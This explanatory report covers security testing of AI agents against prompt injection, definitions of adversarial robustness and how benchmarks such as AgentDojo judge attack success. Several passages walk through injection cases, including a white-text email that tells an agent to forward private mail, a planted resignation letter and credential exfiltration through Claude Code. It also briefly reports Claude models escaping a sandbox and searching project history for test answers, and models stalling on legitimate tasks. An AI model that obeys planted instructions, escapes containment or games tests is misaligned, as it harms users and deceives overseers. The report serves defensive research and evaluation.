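# Security testing of AI agents and the measurement of adversarial robustness

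## AI agents, prompt injection and security testing

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses the steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools. It may read mail, open web pages, edit files or run code on a user's behalf, often from inside the user's accounts. Security testing of agents means attacking them to learn whether an outsider could make them act against their users. Testers are most concerned about prompt injection, in which someone with no authority over the agent inserts instructions into the text it reads. The software-security body OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten risk categories on its list for agents, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026).

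Developers have a commercial reason to test their agents and publish the results. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reviews public comments on agent security collected by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Commenters widely agreed that agents bring new threats and that security concerns hold back adoption. A low attack success rate (the share of attacks that work) is therefore a selling point, but how strong this evidence is depends on what the testers attacked and how hard they tried.

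### What an agent product consists of

An AI agent plans, acts, checks the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until the task is done or it needs the user, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into the model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails around it, the tools it can call, and the environment in which it runs. Two other sources use coarser divisions. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives it tools, and *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) defines an agent as a pair (M, H), where H is everything between the model M, the user and the tools.

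Here, "agent product" means the complete system a user receives: the model, the software that runs it, its tools, its permissions and its safeguards. Permissions determine what the agent may do with a tool. In Anthropic's Claude apps, for instance, a user can let the agent read a calendar but require approval before it sends an invitation. Safeguards are protections outside the model, such as a classifier (usually a smaller model) that checks incoming content for signs of an attack, or a network rule that stops data from leaving.

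A developer can change permissions and safeguards without changing the model, so testing the model alone doesn't measure the product's security. When Anthropic attacked its browser extension running Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model by itself and 1.4% succeeded with the newest safeguards switched on. A badly configured harness or a tool with too much access can also make a product vulnerable, even if its model is well trained.

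### Why reading is dangerous

A language model receives all its input, including the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a stranger's email, as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent that attack by fixing in advance which part of a query is the command, so that the database engine can never interpret the rest as one. A language model has no such division, and predicts the next token from all the text so far.

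Developers train models to follow their user's instructions over those in an email, but training only makes this more likely and doesn't guarantee it. David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with privileges that someone without them tricks into using them on their behalf. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but he doubts that a model ever fully can be, and advises designers to limit the damage instead.

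Confusing an agent does the user little harm if the agent holds nothing worth stealing and cannot act. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together make theft easy: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The theft fails if any one of them is missing. The third is hard to remove, because even a tool that only loads an image from a web address can send stolen text out inside the address. Meta has turned the idea into a design rule, the "Agents Rule of Two". According to Help Net Security, the rule lets an agent work without human approval only if it has no more than two of the three capabilities.

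Willison's list covers data theft, but an attacker may have other goals. An agent that can delete files or send money can do serious harm without leaking any data. For testing, it is better to define the outside channel broadly, as the ability to take any action with significant effects outside the conversation.

### One inbox, one hostile email

The standard illustration is an inbox. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) and Anthropic both use a version of it, and the two combine into one example:

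1. An attacker with no access to the user's account sends the user an email. It looks like a supplier's enquiry. Further down, in white letters on a white background, sits an instruction to forward private messages to an outside address. This planted text is the payload.
2. The user, who has noticed nothing, asks the agent to summarise the unread mail.
3. The agent calls its mail-reading tool. The surrounding software adds the emails, payload included, to the text in front of the model. If the product has a classifier for incoming content, this is where it gets its chance.
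4. The model chooses its next step. It may treat the payload as one more thing an email happens to contain, and carry on summarising. Or it may take the payload as an order, and ask for the tools that search the mailbox and forward what they find.
5. The software compares that request with the permissions. If forwarding needs approval, the user sees a question and can refuse. If the agent has no tool for sending anything, the attack ends here. If sending is always allowed, the messages go.
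6. The user gets a summary, which may look perfectly normal.

Only step 4 depends on the model. *GreyZone* (2026) says more generally that an attack's success depends on both how the agent interprets the content and what controls its environment enforces. Two testers can report different results for the same attack if one stops at step 4 and the other waits to see whether mail leaves the account.

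The approval in step 5 is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show carelessness. But Anthropic also found that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them.

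### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The inbox attack is an indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a tool's output, without talking to the agent directly. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) set out the idea when most work assumed that the attacker was the person typing, and showed that it worked against real systems, including Microsoft's Bing chat. NIST usually calls the result "agent hijacking".

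In a direct prompt injection, the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, typically the developer's. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get a model to produce something it has been trained to refuse. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, thinks the term should not cover jailbreaks, because developers who confuse the two conclude that injection just means a chatbot embarrassing its maker, and ignore it.

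Writers use the term "prompt injection" loosely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) classifies injections by route, as direct if they arrive through user input and indirect if they arrive through tool outputs or retrieved text. This usually gives the same answer as asking who the victim is, but not always. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague and tricked them into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic classifies this as direct injection because the instructions came through the user, even though the user was the victim. The model's training gave little protection because it relies on what the user seems to want, and here the user seemed to have asked for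 these actions. Anthropic concluded that only limits on what the agent could access would have stopped the attack.

Agents also do damage without an attacker. Anthropic distinguishes external attacks from misuse by the user and misbehaviour by the model. As examples of misbehaviour, it reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox (a sealed-off working area) to finish a task and have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. NIST likewise separates attacks through hostile data from the risk that an uncompromised model pursues the wrong objective. If the agent in the example deleted old newsletters when the user had asked only for a summary, it would have overstepped without being hijacked. Testing for this kind of failure requires ambiguous tasks and tempting shortcuts, but no adversary. The focus here is on attacks by outsiders, especially indirect injection.

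### The forms of testing

Six kinds of test are in common use. They differ in what they need and in what they leave behind.

| Form | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Static benchmark | A fixed set of tasks and attacks, replayed against each new model | A success rate, comparable between models |
| Automated red-teaming | An attacking program, computing power, feedback from the target | New attacks, with a record of how the target went wrong |
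| Expert red team | Specialists' time, access to the product, a list of what to protect | Working exploits and advice on repairs |
| Public competition | Many outside attackers, a set of targets and goals | A large pool of attacks and a success rate for each target |
| Bug bounty | A product in use, rules on what counts, money | Separate reports, which the developer checks one by one |
| Penetration test | Permission to attack a whole IT system | A list of weaknesses, in ordinary software as well as in the AI |

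Researchers at ETH Zurich built AgentDojo, a typical static benchmark for indirect injection. It simulates an office workspace, travel booking, Slack and a bank, and pairs a legitimate user task with a malicious one hidden in the data. An attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task, as NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains.

An automated red team searches for new attacks instead of replaying known ones. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent in its Atlas browser, rewarding the model for success. The attacking model drafts a payload, tries it in a simulator, receives a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the draft, repeating this several times. One attack it found resembled the inbox example. An email planted in the mailbox contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter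 to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation letter instead.

Human experts usually begin with a threat model, which states what an attacker knows, what they control and what resources they have. The security firm Trail of Bits did this when Perplexity hired it to examine the Comet browser before launch. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes how the firm mapped the paths by which data could move between the user's machine and Perplexity's servers, then built exploits that used those paths. Each exploit sent the user's Gmail messages to an outside server when the user had only asked for a summary of a web page. When the testers corrected accidental spelling mistakes in one exploit, the agent recognised the text as fraudulent and the attack stopped working, which shows that success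 can depend on details testers are unlikely to think of varying.

A public competition brings in more testers. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one in which over 400 people attacked 13 models using indirect prompt injection.

Bug bounty programs for AI differ in which attacks they reward. The safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March accepts third-party injections that work at least half the time, but excludes jailbreaks. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google's 2025 program pays for consequences such as altered accounts or leaked data, but excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as such. An injection that exposes data might therefore qualify at OpenAI as an injection, but at Google only as a data leak.

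Penetration testing is the oldest of the six and can find flaws that don't involve persuading a model. Anthropic received three reports of attacks on Claude Code that an injection benchmark would have missed, because the attacks relied on the program running code from a downloaded project before asking whether the user trusted it.

### Finding flaws and supporting claims

NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* defines a penetration test as a way of gaining assurance about a system by trying to breach it with an adversary's tools and techniques. Such a test can find flaws so that someone can fix them, or it can support a claim that the system is robust, roughly that it will keep behaving as intended under attack. A tester looking for flaws needs only one success, can use any advantage, and doesn't have to count failures. A claim of robustness has to cover attacks that nobody tried in the test,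 so it needs a stated attacker, a record of both successes and failures, and some reason to think that the attempts represent future attacks. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's experience, lists the distinction between red-teaming and safety benchmarking as one of its eight lessons.

The Comet audit shows the difference. It gave Perplexity exploits to repair and five recommendations, which is what a client wants before launch, but no attack success rate. If the testers had found nothing, Perplexity would have learned something about what those testers could do in the time they had, and much less about what the next attacker could do. A longer list of findings is not necessarily more informative. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that many findings may be the same attack repeated.

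OpenAI's rule that an attack must work at least half the time is sensible for a team that has to reproduce and fix what it receives, but it would be far too lenient as a safety standard. A payload that works one time in five would not qualify for the bounty, yet an attacker who sends ten such emails has an 89% chance that at least one succeeds, assuming each attempt is independent.

Once a developer has trained a model against the attacks found in a test, rerunning those attacks mainly measures how well the model learned to resist them. In 2024 Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor. NIST and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for it. In the office setting, the strongest old attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. A buyer who saw only the 11% figure would have badly underestimated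 the risk.

Fixes in ordinary software tend to last, so a history of findings and fixes provides some evidence of security. If David C is right about confusable deputies, the same history is weaker evidence for an agent, because an attacker can keep rewording a blocked payload. OpenAI calls firm guarantees "challenging" and expects that prompt injection, like online fraud, will never be fully solved. Buyers currently have little evidence for comparing products. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that there was no rigorous, standardised way to compare agents' resistance to injection, and that each company tested its own systems by its own methods, without independent verification.

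## What it would mean for an agent to be robust

The usual definition of robustness comes from research on image classifiers, programs that assign a picture a label such as "cat" or "car". Because a classifier does one narrow job, researchers could define exactly when an attack on it fails, and could sometimes prove that every attack of a given kind fails. Much of that definition has no equivalent for an agent that reads email and web pages.

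### Image classifiers and the ε-ball

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that changes a person can hardly see can make a neural network mislabel a picture. They searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label and always found one. Random changes do far less harm. One network still got 51% of handwritten digits right under noise so heavy that people could barely read them, but it got none right when the digits were altered on purpose, with changes less than a tenth as large. So how well a system handles random disturbance is a poor guide to how well it will withstand an opponent. Accuracy is a poor guide too, since an adversary can often reduce a classifier with better-than-human accuracy to guessing (*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, 2019).

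The matching definition of robustness, for a classifier f and a picture z, is:

f(z + r) = f(z) for every change r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖r‖ is the size of the change, for instance the largest change to any one pixel, and ε is the largest size the definition allows. The pictures within distance ε of z form the "ε-ball" around z, and the classifier is robust at z if it gives them all the same label.

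Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built this into training. Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to make its average error small. They let an attacker change each picture first, within an allowed set S, and then minimised the error that remained:

min over θ of E [ max over r in S of L(θ, z + r, y) ]

L measures how wrong the network is about the true label y, and E is the average over pictures. If the error stays small even when the attacker makes it as large as possible, no allowed change fools the network. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so the researchers approximated it by climbing towards higher error from many random starting points. For some pictures they used 100,000 starts, and the climbs ended at very similar error levels, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that this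 type of search wasn't missing much larger errors. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks kept 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on small colour photographs.

A result like that still depends on the attacks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that the most anyone can usually say after such a test is that a specific attack found nothing. Their method gives a guarantee instead. It adds random noise to a picture many times, asks any existing classifier for a label each time, and returns the most common answer. Suppose the top label comes up with probability at least p_A and every other label with probability at most p_B. Then no change smaller than R can alter the answer, where

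R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R comes to 0.64. The proof works because a small shift of the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, which limits how many votes can change. (The probabilities themselves come from sampling, so the certificate holds with very high confidence rather than certainty.) On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the method certified correct labels for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, which is enough to change one pixel by half its range. At a radius of 3 the figure fell to 12%.

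Real attackers don't have to keep their changes small. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, and the viewers won't mind. The paper describes a range of attackers, from those who must make undetectable changes to those who can submit anything. Someone who emails an agent is close to the second extreme, and the payload doesn't even have to look innocent if it is in white letters on a white background.

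### Three statements about an agent

An agent's output has no single correct label, so a definition of robustness has to begin with the attacker's goal. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) divides the model's input into a context (s, u, d), where s is the system prompt with the developer's instructions, u is the user's message, and d is data such as emails and tool results. The attacker puts a payload x into d, written here as d ⊕ x. A predicate V equals 1 if the attacker reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. In the inbox attack described earlier, u is the request for a summary, d is the unread mail, x is the white text, and V = 1 if private messages reach the outside address.

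If X is the set of payloads that the threat model allows, "robust" can mean at least three things:

1. Worst case: V(s, u, d ⊕ x) = 0 for every x in X.
2. Average: Pr[V(s, u, d ⊕ x) = 1] ≤ ε, when x comes from a stated distribution of attacks D. (ε is now a tolerated failure rate, no longer a distance.)
3. Cost: Pr[A achieves V = 1] ≤ δ, for every attacker A of class T with budget B.

The class T specifies what the attackers know and control. It might contain outsiders who can send email but cannot see how the agent responds. The budget B can limit attempts, money or computing time. A claim about a whole product would also have to cover many tasks and inboxes, not just one context.

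One successful payload refutes the worst-case statement, but failed attempts barely support it because X is so large. If a payload has 100 tokens and each can be any of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible payloads, and a million attempts cover a negligible fraction of them. Image classifiers have the same problem, but the smoothing proof covers every input in the ball at once. There is usually no similar proof for agents, except for some designs that have provable properties because they restrict what the agent can do.

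The average statement is much easier to test. A tester can draw payloads from D and use the share that succeed to estimate the probability, and a larger sample makes the estimate more precise. But the estimate applies only to D. If 5 of the 1,000 payloads in a benchmark work, the attack success rate is 0.5%, but an attacker who learns which five work can send only those. The new attacks described earlier, which succeeded much more often against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed the distribution while the model stayed the same.

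For the cost statement, a successful attack sets an upper bound. If a tester gets through after 40 attempts and $200 of computing, the cheapest attack costs no more than that. A failed attack doesn't set a lower bound, since a better attacker might have succeeded for less. To argue for a lower bound, the tester needs a reason to think their attacker is about as good as any in class T. Mądry and colleagues had such a reason, because their 100,000 climbs ended in much the same place. They compared their approach to cryptography, which also promises security only against attackers with limited computing power.

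Attacks on language models have shown no such regularity. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) reported that people still found stronger attacks than automated search did. Yet by December 2025, OpenAI's automated attacker was finding strategies that the company's human red-teamers had not. If people and programs each find attacks that the other missed, neither search is good evidence of how much effort the easiest attack would take.

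### Text has no natural distance

The ε-ball makes sense for pictures because a small enough change doesn't alter what the picture shows, so the correct label stays the same. Text has no comparable measure. Deleting the word "not" reverses an instruction, while rewording the instruction completely may preserve its meaning. Rando and colleagues observe that researchers therefore almost always let attacks on language models take any form. This is realistic, but it leaves no small, well-defined neighbourhood that a proof could cover.

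Researchers can limit where the payload goes instead of what it contains. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) defines the allowed attacks as every version of the untrusted content that adds the attacker's instructions at a designated place and leaves the original content intact. This definition is precise enough for a test, though it still allows endless attacks. It also excludes an attacker who writes the entire email or web page, because then there is no original content to preserve.

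### Instructions that belong in the data

Ordinary tasks sometimes require an agent to follow instructions in d, so robustness can't be defined as treating everything in d as information and never as an instruction. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to change a password for its user. A tool result tells it to enter a code from the inbox, and the agent must follow that instruction to finish the task. Models trained to resist injection sometimes stopped at this point and asked the user for the code, although the user had told them to complete the task alone. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by security researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, gives the example of an agent that learns to use software from its online documentation. The paper lists a precise definition of separating instructions from data as an open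 research problem.

*On Task, Off Track* has a more workable rule. Untrusted content may guide how the agent does the task, but it cannot authorise the agent to depart from it. The rule allows the password code but not the request to forward private mail. The difficulty is then in deciding what the task includes, which is often unclear.

Even with a clear rule, the model would have to know who wrote each piece of text. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it can never know this perfectly. A model converts trusted and untrusted words into the same kind of internal numbers. Suppose an ideal observer sees one of these internal representations and has to guess whether it came from a trusted source. If both sources are equally likely, the observer's smallest possible error rate is

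P = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the representations of trusted and untrusted text never overlap and 0 if they are distributed identically. Any overlap leaves some error. From this and two further steps (untrusted text feeds into the computation that chooses actions, and finite training cannot check endless ways of encoding a message), they conclude that nothing inside such a model can guarantee perfect protection.

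The theorem is an argument against the worst-case statement only for a model on its own. It doesn't apply if something outside the model decides which tools the model may use, and it doesn't establish how low the average rate could go. The overlap is obvious for single words, since "send" gets the same initial numbers whoever wrote it. But Pant and colleagues assume the overlap, rather than prove it, for the later stages, where the model has combined each word with its surroundings. An unavoidable error can also be very small, such as 1 in 20,000 when TV = 0.9999.

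An agent that knew exactly who wrote everything it read could still be manipulated. A false bank account number on an invoice contains no instruction, but an agent that pays the invoice has done what the attacker wanted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the same point about planted data that ends up in a tool call.

### An email that asks for a reply

Suppose the inbox from the earlier example also contains an email from a real supplier, who asks the user to confirm Thursday's delivery and adds that an automatic reply is fine. If the user has asked only for a summary, the agent should mention the request and send nothing. If the user has asked it to deal with routine supplier mail, it should reply. The data d is the same in both cases and only the user's request u differs, so a V that checked only whether the agent sent an email would be wrong in one of them.

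*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) reports a large version of this test, with 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which either invited an automatic reply or claimed that the recipient's assistant already had permission to send one. The researchers tested each email with a user request that allowed replies and with one that allowed only reading. The open model Llama 3.3 70B replied over 97% of the time when replies were allowed. When only reading was allowed, it still replied to 50% of the plain invitations and 54% of the emails that claimed permission. A version trained to resist injection did worse, replying to 85% and 88%. Newer models handle these emails better. In a sample of 150 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 replied without permission in fewer than 1%, but an attacker who could revise the emails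 succeeded in 96.7%.

Claims of permission are hard for an agent to handle because some of them are true. An agent might see the same message whether the user really told the supplier that the assistant would confirm deliveries or an attacker invented this. It must then reply with the same probability p in both cases, so it carries out the attack in one with probability p and blocks the legitimate reply in the other with probability 1 − p. These two error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more, however capable the agent is.

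This is the core of a theorem by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, which they limit to cases where such a pair of situations exists. They don't prove that every product has one. An agent that can ask the user, or check a signed record of the permission, can tell the two situations apart. Their argument that agents "may always" fall for injections also rests on their judgement that attackers can keep inventing contexts and that each method of checking covers only some of them. That seems plausible for an agent with broad powers and little supervision, but less so for one that can only confirm deliveries.

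The contents of the reply also matter. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) considers an assistant that may send its user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. A classical security property called noninterference would require that nothing an outsider receives depends on the user's private data. The assistant violates this requirement even when it works as intended, because the calendar is private. Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that carries out the same plan but never obeys untrusted content, and counts as a leak only what the reference agent would never have revealed. An attacker who uses an injection to get the calendar gains nothing, because an honest meeting request would have produced the same calendar, but an injection that makes the assistant include a password reset code causes a leak. The comparison requires a plan fixed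 before the agent reads anything untrusted, and it covers only leaks, not attacks that do other damage, such as deleting files.

Dhouib and colleagues use a different comparison. Their ideal agent behaves with the payload present as the original, undefended model would have behaved without it. This definition has the advantage that it doesn't require sorting instructions from data, but it does require a clean version of the same content. Testers have one because they added the payload themselves, whereas an email written entirely by an attacker has no clean version.

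### Vague requests, random outputs and changing products

Users rarely say exactly what they are delegating. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested 300 conversations in which a user let the agent handle one type of request from a colleague, without saying what was off limits, and the colleague then asked for something outside that scope. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4, three leading models of the time, complied in 30% to 36% of cases. After the agent had seen some ordinary requests from the same colleague, the rates fell to 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 24% for the other two. No attacker was trying to fool the agent in these tests, but it had to guess what the user meant.

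Spelling out the limits helps. In another of their experiments, GPT-5.4 sent unapproved messages to outsiders in 34% of scenarios, but in none when the user had said that external communication needed approval. OpenAI similarly advises people to give its browser agent specific tasks rather than broad permission to act on their email. A benchmark avoids the problem by writing the answer into V in advance. This makes its scores clear but leaves out many requests that real users make.

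Randomness complicates the formulas. A language model usually picks each token partly by chance, so the same payload can fail on Monday and work on Tuesday. V is then a random quantity, and the worst-case statement demands that no payload work on any run. A more realistic version limits the success probability of the best payload:

max over x in X of Pr[V(s, u, d ⊕ x) = 1] ≤ δ

Even a small δ adds up over many attempts, as with the repeated emails in the bug bounty example. The weakness remains without the randomness, since an attacker can still look for wording that works every time.

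Finally, the product may change after it is tested. Rando and colleagues complain that companies update closed models without notice, so researchers often can't tell which version they attacked. Some updates are responses to tests. In December 2025, OpenAI gave all users of its Atlas browser a newly trained model and stronger safeguards after its automated attacker found a new class of attacks. Strictly speaking, each of the three statements applies only to one version of the product, with one set of tools and permissions.

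### An agent that does nothing

An agent that ignores every request satisfies all three statements, because V is 0 for every payload, the average success rate is 0, and no attack succeeds at any budget. Dongol makes this point about a security monitor that denies every tool call, and Rando and colleagues make it about a model that refuses every request.

Partial versions of the same failure are a greater practical concern because they can look like good security. A model that gives up early encounters fewer payloads and so gets a lower attack success rate. Dhouib and colleagues therefore also report benign utility, the share of tasks the agent completes when it is not under attack, and utility under attack, the share it completes when it is. On the AgentDojo benchmark, their training method cut the attack success rate of a Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0% and raised utility under attack from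 64.0% to 80.5%, while lowering benign utility by one percentage point. A rival method achieved the same attack success rate but lowered benign utility by seven points, a difference that the attack success rate alone would not have shown.

Measuring task completion can also miss differences between models. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian told an ordinary Llama model and a version trained against injection to summarise emails and warn about suspicious ones. Neither model obeyed any of the 4,300 injections, but the ordinary model warned about 90% of them and the trained version about only 55%.

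A usable definition therefore has to combine any of the three statements with a minimum level of usefulness, both with and without an attack. The right minimum depends on the job. An agent that asks for confirmation before every payment may be fine for someone who pays three invoices a month but useless to an accounts department.

### Can prompt injection be solved?

David C of the NCSC (8 December 2025) and OpenAI (22 December 2025) both doubt that prompt injection can ever be fully prevented. David C advised against using language models at all in systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk, and warned buyers about products that claim to "stop" injection. OpenAI was more hopeful about progress. It expected to keep making attacks harder and more expensive, and wanted people eventually to trust its agent as they would a competent colleague who knows about security. Such a colleague still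 falls for a scam occasionally, so OpenAI was not promising worst-case robustness. Its goal is closer to the cost statement, which limits the probability that an attacker with a given budget succeeds, but OpenAI gave no figures for the budget or the probability.

Some later work is at least as sceptical. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data, and recommends enforcing limits outside the model. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, concludes that published defences reduce the risk but are not a general solution.

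Low attack success rates in 2026 have encouraged a more optimistic view. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The result depended on two safeguards, one that scans incoming content and one that blocks dangerous actions, and without them the success rate was 3.7%. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against the earlier Opus 4.8.

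These results are compatible with the doubts of December 2025. David C and OpenAI doubted that anyone could rule out every attack, while the browser result is an average over a particular set of attacks. Even for that set, zero successes in 129 scenarios would be unsurprising if the true rate were 2%. Some attacks worked in the Gray Swan test, which already contradicts the claim that no attack can succeed. Still, the progress is real, and a low average rate may be all that many users need. Calling the problem solved would require evidence about attackers who weren't in the test, including those who can send the same email to thousands of inboxes and profit if only a few agents obey it.

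## How a test is set up and how success is judged

A test of indirect injection needs a user's task, an attacker's goal that the user never asked for, and a way to check which of them the agent carried out. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combined these in a design that researchers still use, often with the original tasks.

### One run in AgentDojo

The tester first picks a user task in one of AgentDojo's four simulated environments, each with data that the agent's tools can read and change. The office workspace, for example, has an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive with invented contents. The first version had 97 user tasks, such as counting the day's appointments. Each task comes with a list of tool calls that solve it and a short program that checks whether the agent succeeded.

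Next, the tester places the payload in one of the data's marked slots, where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. The list of correct tool calls shows what the agent will have to read, so the tester can choose a slot the agent is almost sure to reach. For the appointments task, that could be the description of a calendar entry.

The attacker's goal is a second task with its own checking program. In the workspace environment, for example, one goal is to email a security code to the attacker. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every goal in the same environment, so the workspace's 40 user tasks and 6 goals give 240 cases. The four environments together give 629. A template turns each goal into a payload. The most effective of the original templates presents the goal as an important message from the user that the agent must deal with before anything else.

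Then the agent runs, calling tools until it gives a final answer. Afterwards, one program checks whether the user got the right answer, and the other checks whether the code went to the attacker. The agent may have done both, only one or neither.

By 2026 the benchmark had grown to 949 cases, according to *SecOPD* (2026). All the new cases are in the workspace environment, which now has 14 goals. Some of the additions involve mass data theft and came from *agentdojo inspect*, a US government version. Researchers now use AgentDojo largely to test other work. *StepGuard* (2026) tests a guard model that checks tool calls before they run, and *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks for three of the four environments. Debenedetti and colleagues wanted people to keep adding attacks, but many evaluations, including the one in *SecOPD*, still use only the "important message" template.

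Attack success rates vary widely between models. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) tested seven fixed attack templates on ten recent models. The attack success rate was 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.8% for GPT-5.5, but 83.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 2024, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. That pattern no longer holds in general, since Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also completed over 90% of the user tasks while under attack.

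### Programs, parsers and judges

AgentDojo's checkers are programs that read the state of the environment. Debenedetti and colleagues preferred them to a model acting as judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. However, a program detects only the outcomes it was written to check for. One goal in the travel environment is to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o often did only one of the two. This counts as a failed attack, so the success rate for this goal was 0%, even though an unwanted hotel booking alone would probably harm the user.

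A simpler checker looks only at the agent's tool calls. In the InjecAgent benchmark, as *SecInfer* (2025) describes it, an attack succeeds if the model produces the malicious call. This doesn't require a working environment, but, as in the inbox example, a permission rule might still block the call, or the model might get the details wrong. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, DirectInject, counts any executable call to the target function as a success, whatever the arguments, even if an email goes to the wrong address. A checker can also miss a successful attack if it checks for one tool and the agent does the same damage with another.

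The definition of a successful attack can strongly affect the measured success rate. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) describe a filter they built to remove suspicious instructions from tool outputs. With GPT-4o, it reduced the attack success rate to 0% on AgentDojo but only to 16.3% on another benchmark, Agent Security Bench. They attribute the remaining successes to that benchmark's rule that any use of an attacker's tool counts as a success, even though several of those tools do nothing harmful.

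A model acting as judge can assess long and varied runs for which nobody could write a rule in advance, but its errors can be large. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini's verdicts with those of AgentDojo's programs. The judge identified every successful attack, but only 29.4% of the attacks on GPT-5 that it labelled successful actually were. Given its overall accuracy of 85.9%, this implies a success rate of about 20% by its verdicts, when the true rate was about 6%. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, it labelled nearly every attack a success, when only about half were. This judge had a harder task than most because it was given only the agent's first response, and it was used to guide a search for attacks rather than to produce a final score.

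### Errors when success is rare

The same checker can be adequate for a vulnerable agent and useless for a robust one. Suppose p is the true success rate, s is the share of successful attacks that the checker recognises, and f is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The reported rate is then, on average,

q = p × s + (1 − p) × f

If half of all attacks truly succeed, wrongly counting 2% of the failed attacks as successes adds only one percentage point to the reported rate. But suppose that only 3 of AgentDojo's original 629 cases are real successes, a true rate of about 0.5%. The same error rate then adds about 13 false successes and raises the reported rate to 2.5%, about five times the true rate.

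Missed successes are a worse problem than false ones when a tester wants to claim a rate of zero. If the checker detects each real success only half the time, it will miss all three real successes in one test out of eight, and the tester will report 0%. False successes are fairly quick to correct by reading the 16 or so transcripts that the checker flagged, but finding the missed ones would mean reading the other 600.

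### Choices that move the result

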